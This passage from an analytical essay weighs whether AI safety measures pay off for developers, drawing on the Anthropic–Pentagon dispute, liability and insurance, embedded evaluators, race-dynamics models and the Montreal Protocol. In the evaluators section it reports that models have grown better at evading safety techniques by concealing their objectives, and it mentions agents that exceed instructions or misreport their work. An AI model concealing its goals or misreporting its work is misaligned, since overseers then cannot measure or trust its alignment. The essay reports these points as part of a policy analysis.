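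Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The company refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and in March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Defence contractors then had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the department (Fortune, 2026).

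Anthropic sued, and its executives described the damage in court filings, summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). They expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from the department itself. They also said that one partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in sales. The blacklisting had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and another financial company had halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The chief financial officer warned that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

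Consumers, by contrast, moved towards Claude, which became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, and some people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% on 28 February. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

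Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes this largely to stronger competition from other companies' models.

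These figures suggest that the dispute did not do lasting damage to Anthropic's sales, though nobody knows how much it would have sold otherwise. The executives who forecast heavy losses were trying to persuade a court to act, so they had reason to emphasise the harm. Downloads are weak evidence of a gain, because many people use the app without paying.

Neither group of customers was probably putting a price on safety, either. The financial company that cut its contract mentioned the Pentagon situation, not any objection to Anthropic's limits. The people who switched to Claude were mostly supporting a principle, since few would ever be targets of an autonomous weapon. Their support shows that people sometimes reward a developer for protecting others, at least when the story is in the news and switching is free.

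The cost of such a stand depends on who the developer's customers are. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. A developer that relied on defence work would have lost a larger share of its revenue by refusing.

In August, a district court ruled for Anthropic on one of the two designations. In September, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, a safeguard built into a model can be a legal reason to exclude its developer from defence work, which would make the private return on such safeguards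 negative for some companies.

### Liability and its ceiling

The law can reward care that customers don't notice. If a safeguard prevents an accident whose victims would have won $20 million in court, the developer saves $20 million. If the victims would have had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the developer saves $4 million on average, although the safeguard prevents just as much harm.

Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to test how often victims can succeed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death. Harm in such cases is easier to trace than most because the conversations leave a written record. A fraud victim, by contrast, may never learn which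 model wrote the message that deceived them.

Even a perfect court could not collect more than a company has. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a developer will cause $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a measure that removes the risk is worth up to $1 billion to society. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would pay at most a tenth of what the measure is worth. A developer worth $10 billion would pay at most a hundredth.

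Part of that loss would occur without any lawsuit. If the disaster destroyed $60 billion of the developer's value by driving away customers, a court could take only the remaining $40 billion. Liability would then add just $0.04 billion to the developer's incentive to take care. The effect is weaker still if the owners expect the government to rescue them.

The amount the largest AI developers can pay in damages has risen quickly. In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion and that most AI start-ups would go bankrupt, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. By May 2026, Anthropic's estimated value was $965 billion, according to The Indian Express, and thezvi puts its funds on hand at $131 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would no longer ruin it. The limit on what a developer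 can pay still matters for smaller developers and for the very worst disasters.

Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the client firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability on top of what the firms already bear makes each accident more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

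### When insurers can reward safety

An insurer rewards safety if it charges careful customers less. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $500 million. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk should lower the premium by $5 million a year, even if no accident ever happens, so the developer gains by buying it if it costs less than that per year.

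This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard. If it can't, the premium stays at $10 million and insurance makes matters worse, because the developer no longer pays for its own accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Some government schemes have the same defect. The American programme that backs up terrorism insurance charges almost flat rates, and there is evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad have.

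*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Managers often stay in a post for only a few years, so they have little personal reason to prevent a disaster that will probably happen after they leave, if at all. A premium puts the cost of that risk in this year's budget. Insurers are also used to estimating small risks, and they can pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly support an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

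Developers may not buy such insurance unless the law requires it. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm. Full cover would cost about $20 million a year, but without insurance the owners' expected loss is only $1 million, because they can lose no more than the company's value. They have no reason to pay twenty times as much to protect other people. If the law required full cover, removing the risk would save them $20 million a year instead of $1 million. Research on environmental damage has found that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

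Insurance coverage is also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most that a single company can insure at about $20 billion, which would cover 2% of the harm from the $1,000 billion disaster. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Existing insurance policies usually exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer will pay for a single claim. They probably cover most small AI accidents, such as wrong information or copyright violations, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general policies. Insurance therefore tends to be available for the accidents that customers already notice. The proposed remedy is a law requiring the leading developers to insure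 against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would have to monitor the developers closely in order to charge the more careful ones lower premiums.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders much closer access to their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

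Better information could greatly increase the private return. In this section's first example, buyers would pay 12 more for a safer model, and the return had to be above 4 for the safety measure to be dominant. If 20% of buyers can recognise the safer model, the return is 2.4. If evaluators' reports raised that share to 50%, the return would be 6, and the measure would become dominant without any change in its cost.

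Reports can also put pressure on developers that don't publish them. If developers with good results can easily prove them, buyers will suspect that a developer without a report has something to hide. A developer with average results is then better off publishing than letting buyers assume it is the worst. But this works only if buyers can compare the reports, which is difficult when each evaluator examines different questions at a different company.

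Evaluators face some of the same difficulties as developers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. As a result, the company says, it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Employee-like access helps because evaluators can see how a company trains and uses a model as well as how the model behaves in tests, but they still can't see everything it might do after release.

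Most customers would probably not pay much more for a lower risk of disasters that mainly harm other people, even if an evaluator's report convinced them that the risk was lower. Insurers would have a stake in reducing that risk if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, and they could use evaluators' findings to set premiums. For now, the reports are more likely to affect sales when they reveal faults that would harm customers themselves, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work.

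## Does the private return survive a race and imitation by rivals?

A private return is most likely to survive a race if it arrives soon and does not depend on winning. Savings on running costs can meet both conditions. A reputation for safety that takes years to build may not, because a developer that has fallen behind by then has fewer customers to reward it for being safe. Imitation by rivals can take away much of what a developer earns from inventing a safety measure, but it usually leaves developers with a reason to keep using the measure.

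In the earlier example, a private return had to be above 4 to make a safety measure the dominant choice. Suppose the measure returns 12 in two years, but only if the developer is still among the leaders then. A developer with a 50% chance of that should value the return at 6, which is enough, but one with a 25% chance should value it at 3, which is too little. If the measure also slows development, adopting it lowers that chance further.

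### Returns that only the winner receives

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

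Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Extra safety makes a team's own project more likely to succeed, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. Extra safety also makes the team less likely to win. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

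Whether a private return raises safety in this race depends on who receives it. Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are still 1, and each unit of safety earns an extra 0.2. If both teams receive the return, win or lose, they raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.7. If only the winner receives it, they stay at 0.5, because winning is worth 20% more at every safety level and the best level doesn't change. If enmity (e) is 0.8 instead, a return that only the winner receives lowers safety slightly, from 0.625 to 0.6, because it makes losing to a successful rival worse relative to winning.

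### When careless developers move faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, with revenue from products in each round and a large prize at the end. Careless developers avoid the cost of safety and work faster. The speed ratio is careless developers' speed divided by careful developers' speed, so at a ratio of 1.5, careless developers need two-thirds of the time. But with probability p, a careless developer suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

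Developers in this model tend to imitate whoever is doing better. If the prize is close and much larger than the revenue along the way, two thresholds decide the outcome:

- Imitation favours safety if p is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × speed ratio).
- Carelessness is better for the developers as a group if p is below 1 − 1 ÷ (speed ratio).

With a speed ratio of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.78 and 0.33. Between them, developers would do better if all were careful, but imitation leads them to be careless.

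In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. Two careful developers get 50 each per round. A careless developer racing a careful one wins the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds, which is worth 150 per round, but if p is 0.6 it keeps 40% of this on average. The table shows one developer's payoff per round, leaving out the much smaller product revenue.

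| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 60 | 30 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma that becomes a stag hunt when p rises above 0.67, but imitation still leads to carelessness until p reaches 0.78. Even then, safety is not a dominant strategy, because a careful developer gets nothing if its rival is careless.

A private return would have to exceed 30 per round to make safety dominant in the table. The market for AI products in this example is worth only 4 per round, so no safety measure could earn that much from sales. If the race lasted a million rounds instead, the prize would be worth just 0.01 per round, and a return of about 0.2 would be enough, assuming nobody detects carelessness. Whether a private return survives a race therefore depends heavily on how close developers think the prize is.

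Safety usually prevails in these long races. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take more risk, because developers would earn more by moving faster. They base this advice on the average payoff in the race and don't count harm to outsiders. Adding more developers widens the range of p in which the dilemma occurs, because a single careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

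### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced their company 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it 1.5 steps and earned more points. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

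Only a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all the points earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows the average points for players who always make the same choice, and the bonus that would make always playing safe better than always playing unsafe against either kind of opponent.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
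|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Safe against an unsafe rival** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe against a safe rival** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Both unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Bonus needed for safety** | 55.8 | 21.8 | 1.4 |
| **Unsafe choices in the experiment** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The researchers preregistered two main questions before collecting the data. They expected people to play safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found no difference. They also asked whether people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play, and it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that many people began with an unsafe choice and then responded to their opponent.

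The payoffs may partly explain why the two higher risks had the same effect. In both cases, a player's best reply is to match an opponent who always plays safe or always plays unsafe. The higher of the two risks makes a race between two unsafe players much worse for both, but neither gains by switching to safe play alone.

Players responded to each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This finding was exploratory, and in the preregistered type of regression the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind made unsafe choices more likely when both players had just played safe, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

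The experiment is a poor guide to how often AI companies would cut corners on safety. Participants decided alone, within two minutes, for a few pounds, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game. Companies have lawyers, customers and months to plan, and they may calculate payoffs more carefully. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. But they make it plausible that a decision-maker will watch a rival's last move more closely than a change in its own risk. So a company might overlook a modest private return when a competitor speeds up.

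### When a disaster ends everyone's profits

In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a setback hurts only the careless developer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms can race at top speed or "pace" by staying level with safety knowledge.

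Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both slow to the speed of safety knowledge, so the firms do better racing together if the annual risk of disaster is below 5%. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points of annual growth while its rival keeps going, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of more than 10% a year.

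| Annual risk while AI is ahead of safety | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, because constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. A private return can help by making a firm willing to slow down alone at a lower level of risk. For example, if slowing down also brought a leading firm extra sales worth 3% of its value each year, it would slow down alone at any risk above 7%, instead of 10%. Above the upper limit, firms would slow down without a private return, because each has enough of its own profits to protect.

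Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed, the limits would fall to 2% and 4%. But the firms in this model choose only how fast to develop AI, so the model cannot show whether they would pay for the safety research themselves.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival would respond to racing by racing too. A firm that develops AI secretly can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, if the annual risk is 6% and firms discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing is possible only if new capabilities stay hidden for no more than about two years. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Secrecy matters less at higher risks, and below 5% the firms race even if neither can hide its progress.

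Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example with μ and e at 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so information mainly helps them judge when reducing safety is to their advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so information also lets them respond to a rival that accelerates. AI developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms while they expect many more rounds of competition, but a developer that expects to win with its next model is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' teams.

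### More competitors and a larger prize

A safety measure that saves money gives a developer more resources, which it can spend on safety or speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

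In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan considers the similar puzzle of why the United States and China are both speeding up when investors normally delay very uncertain projects. Waiting offers little protection if a rival's failure would ruin both sides.

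In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms but increases it once their number passes the critical level. Lower running costs leave each firm with more resources, so whether they make the industry safer could depend on how many firms are competing.

Economists disagree about the effect of competition itself. In Polborn's model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor determines which levels of activity can be equilibria, so a private return that changed the behaviour of everyone except that competitor might make little difference.

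Gan measures how strongly a race discourages delay. In the main scenario, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative risk measure by at least 8.3 percentage points. Acting jointly, the three developers would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from the desire to receive profits sooner, 0.5 from each developer's neglect of its rivals' losses, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for commercial leadership.

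These figures also imply how large a private return must be to keep a developer at the pace that is best for the group. At that pace, a developer that arrives a month before its rivals gains about 2.7% of its total expected earnings. If those earnings are $1 trillion, slower and safer development would have to bring in about $27 billion for each month of delay, more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the required return falls to about $5 billion for each month of delay.

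Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing on research, which makes these amounts illustrations, not estimates. Still, they suggest that ordinary product returns could hardly offset the losses from a long delay in a close race. Such returns are better suited to motivating measures that cause little delay, such as a cheap filter or a change in how a model answers.

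A return that reaches only one developer also has a limited effect. If one of the three developers in Gan's model slows to the pace that is best for the group, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three slowed to that pace. When safety research becomes more productive, the developers race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

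### Adopting a safety measure and inventing one

A developer that adopts a known safety measure pays only to use it. Inventing one also requires paying for research that may fail, and rivals may then copy the result. A measure can therefore be every developer's best choice once it exists, even if none would have paid to invent it.

Suppose a measure costs 10 a year to use and gives each of two developers a shared benefit of 6. It also gives its user a private return of 8, which can come from customers who leave a less safe rival or from lower running costs. Developer A invents the measure, and B may copy it. Each cell lists A's yearly result first.

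| Source of the private return | Only A uses the measure | Both use it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers taken from the rival | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Lower running costs | 4, 6 | 10, 10 |

In both rows, B gains 4 by copying the measure. When the return comes from customers, copying halves A's result, because A no longer takes business from B. But A would fall from 2 to −2 by dropping the measure, so adoption is still dominant. A has lost its advantage as the inventor, and its private return now comes from keeping customers rather than winning them.

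Suppose instead that A must decide whether to invent the measure. The research costs 15, and the measure stays useful for five years. In the first row, A earns 20 over that time if B never copies the measure and 10 if B copies it immediately. A should pay for the research only if it expects to keep the measure to itself for more than two and a half years. Immediate copying would be better for the two developers together because they would earn 20 in total, but each would rather wait for the other to pay for the research.

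When the return comes from lower running costs, A gains from being copied. Its annual result rises from 4 to 10, because B's use of the measure gives A another shared benefit without reducing A's savings. A therefore has a reason to publish the method. It would still prefer B to do the research. Price competition might also force both to pass some of the savings on to customers.

Training on human feedback spread after OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, which supports the claim about adoption. Once every leading chatbot had this training, it no longer set any of them apart, but dropping it would have left a developer with a worse product. OpenAI may have earned a good deal from its head start with ChatGPT, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much of that gain came from training on human feedback, or of how quickly imitation reduced it.

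Other cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published their work on probes. Publishing makes sense for a method whose main benefit is a smaller computing bill, but the two companies may have developed their versions independently. Anthropic had likewise moved towards safe partial answers before OpenAI published its work on them. If rivals are likely to find the same method themselves, a developer that keeps it secret holds its advantage for less time, and so has less reason to do the research.

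These examples probably make imitation look more common than it is. Outsiders can see the methods that developers publish and use, but not those they keep secret, and they hear little about research that went unfunded because rivals would have shared the benefit. Publishing a method also doesn't show that a developer adopted it. For example, OpenAI's publication of its process supervision research doesn't show that o1 used the method.

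### When rivals copy capabilities too

Rivals can also copy the advances that put a developer ahead in the race. This could protect the private return on safety, because being first is worth less if the lead soon disappears. In Gan's model, the race to be first ends if every developer immediately publishes its capabilities findings. Nobody can get ahead, and each developer's research brings all of them closer to both the prize and the danger, so each has reason to slow to the pace that is best for the group.

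In practice, developers publish late and keep much of their research private, which preserves part of their lead. Foreign rivals can use whatever they do publish. Rivals may also shorten a leader's advantage by distilling its models, but the copies may lack safeguards. Publishing safety methods alone would not end the race, because a developer could use them and still gain by finishing first.

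## Do private returns make it easier to agree on the remaining safety work?

Private returns probably do little to help developers agree on unprofitable safety work. A developer takes profitable measures with or without an agreement, so it can't offer them to its rivals in exchange for costly ones. A private return on a costly measure can even reduce the number of developers willing to sign up, if the return is too small to make the measure worth taking regardless of what rivals do. Private returns help more if the agreement penalises developers that cheat or stay out, because a smaller penalty is then enough to deter them.

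Suppose a misuse filter is worth 3 to a developer after its cost, while tests for catastrophic capabilities cost 10 and bring the developer a shared benefit of 2. Under an agreement that covers both, the developer is 5 worse off than if it did neither. If it leaves, it can keep the filter and skip the tests, which makes it 3 better off than if it did neither. It therefore gains 8 by leaving, the same as if the agreement covered only the tests. Combining the two helps only if the developer can't get the return on the filter without also doing the tests, for example because customers pay extra for a certificate that requires both.

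### Agreements that hold themselves together

No world government can force a country to keep an environmental treaty, so economists study treaties that countries would keep voluntarily. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994) used two models of such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found that they achieve little when many countries are involved.

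Finus and Rübbelke asked whether private benefits would improve matters. In their simplest model, the members of an agreement decide together whether to cut emissions, and everyone else decides alone. In the notation used for developers, n members gain by acting together, or at least break even, if

ns + r ≥ c

The stable agreement is the smallest one that satisfies this condition. Suppose there are ten developers, a measure costs 10, and each developer that takes it gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2. Taking the measure is then a dominant strategy only if the private return is above 8.

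| Private return (r) | Developers that act | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Result for each if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 9 | 10, without any agreement | – | – | 19 |

A private return shrinks the agreement because it makes smaller groups willing to continue, so a developer can leave a larger group without causing it to collapse. Suppose the private return is 3 and five developers have signed. Each gets 3. If one leaves, the other four still gain 1 each by continuing, so they continue, and the one that left gets 8 instead of 3 without contributing. An agreement of five therefore doesn't last, because each member gains by leaving. If only four have signed and one leaves, the remaining three would lose 1 each by continuing, so they stop. The one that left then gets 0 instead of 1, so nobody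 leaves an agreement of four.

A private return of 7 is worse than no return in this example. The ten developers together get 34 instead of 50, even though the measure is worth more to anyone who takes it. The public is also less protected, because two developers act instead of five. Members could try to prevent this by promising to disband if anyone left. But if one of the ten left, the other nine would each be better off carrying on, so the promise would be hard to believe.

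In Finus and Rübbelke's other two models, countries choose how much to do. The first is like the earlier model of safety effort, in which each extra unit costs more than the last. A stable agreement has three members, whatever the private return. It closes 45% of the gap between what developers earn acting separately and what they could earn together when there are five developers, and 12% when there are ten. A private return makes every developer do more, but it doesn't change these percentages.

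In the second, each extra unit of effort also becomes less valuable as the total rises, and no agreement with more than two members is stable. A private return occasionally makes a two-country agreement possible where there would otherwise be none, but almost never when there are ten or more countries in total.

Finus and Rübbelke conclude that private benefits give countries a reason to act but also a reason to leave a treaty, since they can enjoy those benefits without one. The countries in their models are all alike. This is a serious limitation because AI developers differ in size and in what they would lose from an accident, so some might stay in an agreement that others would leave.

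The result is more hopeful in Pittel and Rübbelke's game of chicken, where a private benefit makes each country more willing to take part. The results differ partly because the game has only two countries, so there is no large group to shrink. The game of chicken may better describe two leading developers that both fear a disaster, while the treaty model may better describe a larger industry.

### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

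The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that global emissions of these chemicals fell by more than 95% and attributes the treaty's success largely to American self-interest. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits to the United States. Sunstein takes the EPA's figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, from a book by Barrett.

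| | United States acts alone | All parties act |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Cost to the United States** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefit** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The benefits came mainly from preventing skin cancer and cataracts. The benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so it would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overestimated it fiftyfold. Sunstein concludes that the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and other important countries gained by cutting emissions whatever anyone else did. The American share of the benefit, s, was larger than c without any private return, so the United States was in the position of Olson's privileged group.

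But if the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the damage. Without controls, the ozone layer was expected to shrink by 50% by 2100. The expected loss was 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty. The United States needed other countries to act, and many of them had less to gain. Barrett (1999) includes ozone among the problems that, in their basic form, resemble a prisoner's dilemma or share some of its features. That could describe the situation of these other countries, even though it did not describe that of the United States.

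The treaty gave poorer countries more time and set up a fund to help them, initially of $400 million. It also threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must likewise enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

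Penalties of this kind can reverse the effect of a private return, so that it makes a full agreement easier to reach. Suppose each member of the ten-developer agreement refuses to do business with outsiders, which costs an outsider 1 per member and costs the members nothing. With no private return, an outsider gains by joining only if all nine others are members. It then avoids a penalty of 9 and gets a shared benefit of 2 from its own measure, at a cost of 10. With a return of 3, it gains by joining once six others have joined, and with a return of 7, two are enough. In practice, refusing business is costly for the members too, which is one reason outsiders may doubt the threat.

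American companies also had a commercial interest in the treaty. In the 1970s, an executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told the Senate that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was speculative. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, DuPont supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein says the reasons remain unclear, but thinks American producers probably expected to do better than foreign competitors at selling substitutes. CFCs were also not especially profitable. DuPont's return depended partly on the treaty, because broad participation would create a larger market for substitutes and stop production from moving to countries that had not signed.

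### What a comparable AI measure would need

An AI safety measure would be comparable if at least one leading developer gained by adopting it alone, even after losing some customers to careless rivals. This last condition is harder for a company to meet than for a country, because a developer's customers can leave within days. The United States could ban CFCs in spray cans without risking the loss of its citizens to other countries.

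Cheap misuse filters are probably the closest match. The developer in the earlier example would pay about $10 million a year for one, so preventing one serious scandal might pay for several years of filtering. The filter would have to be worth about $650 million a year to the developer to match the American margin on ozone, and nobody has published an estimate of its value. The developer needs the filter to be worth only slightly more than it costs to adopt it, but a wide margin would make the decision much easier when the benefits are so uncertain.

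Public concern also helped with ozone. Skin cancer is a familiar danger, and American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned most uses of CFCs in them. They gave up little by doing so. People who use AI at work would find it harder to give up a capable model to avoid a danger they have never seen.

Withholding a valuable capability is more like the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States refused to ratify. Prominent analyses at the time suggested that the treaty would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, even if every party complied. A developer that withholds a profitable biology feature is in a similar position, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

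### Voluntary commitments between developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements to the race model from *To regulate or not*. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to be careful throughout. The commitment applies only if both make it, and a developer that declines can be careless without being punished. If a developer breaks its commitment, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed.

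Some developers in the model are careful only if their rival has also committed, which gives the rival a reason to commit. In the earlier example from this race, two careful developers earned 50 each per round, and a careless one earned 60 against a careful rival but 30 against a careless one. A developer that refuses to commit can now expect to face a careless rival and earn 30, so it does better by committing and earning 50.

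The developer would do better still by committing and then cheating, which is worth 60 if nobody punishes it. Careless developers move at a speed of 1.5 and careful ones at 1. If punishment takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's, the careful developer is faster, at 0.7 against 0.5. If it takes 1 off both, the careful developer stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that some developers committed and then cheated when punishing slowed the punisher this much.

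At risk levels where developers would do better if all were careful, commitments generally led to less carelessness than punishment without commitments. At low risk, developers could still decline commitments and move fast, which Han and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids slowing useful innovation. Their measure of what is best for the group leaves out harm to people outside the race.

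A private return could support such a commitment. In the example, a return above 10 per round would remove the gain from cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement. Without an agreement, safety became the dominant choice only when the return exceeded 30. The product market in the example is worth only 4 per round, so a return from sales could reduce the punishment needed to deter cheating but not replace it.

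It is less clear how one AI company could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment might work by damaging a cheating company's public reputation. This would require someone to discover the cheating, and customers or employees to care about it.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that he was asking for enough time to make models safe and let outsiders check them, not for a pause in training. Under his proposal, leading companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries.

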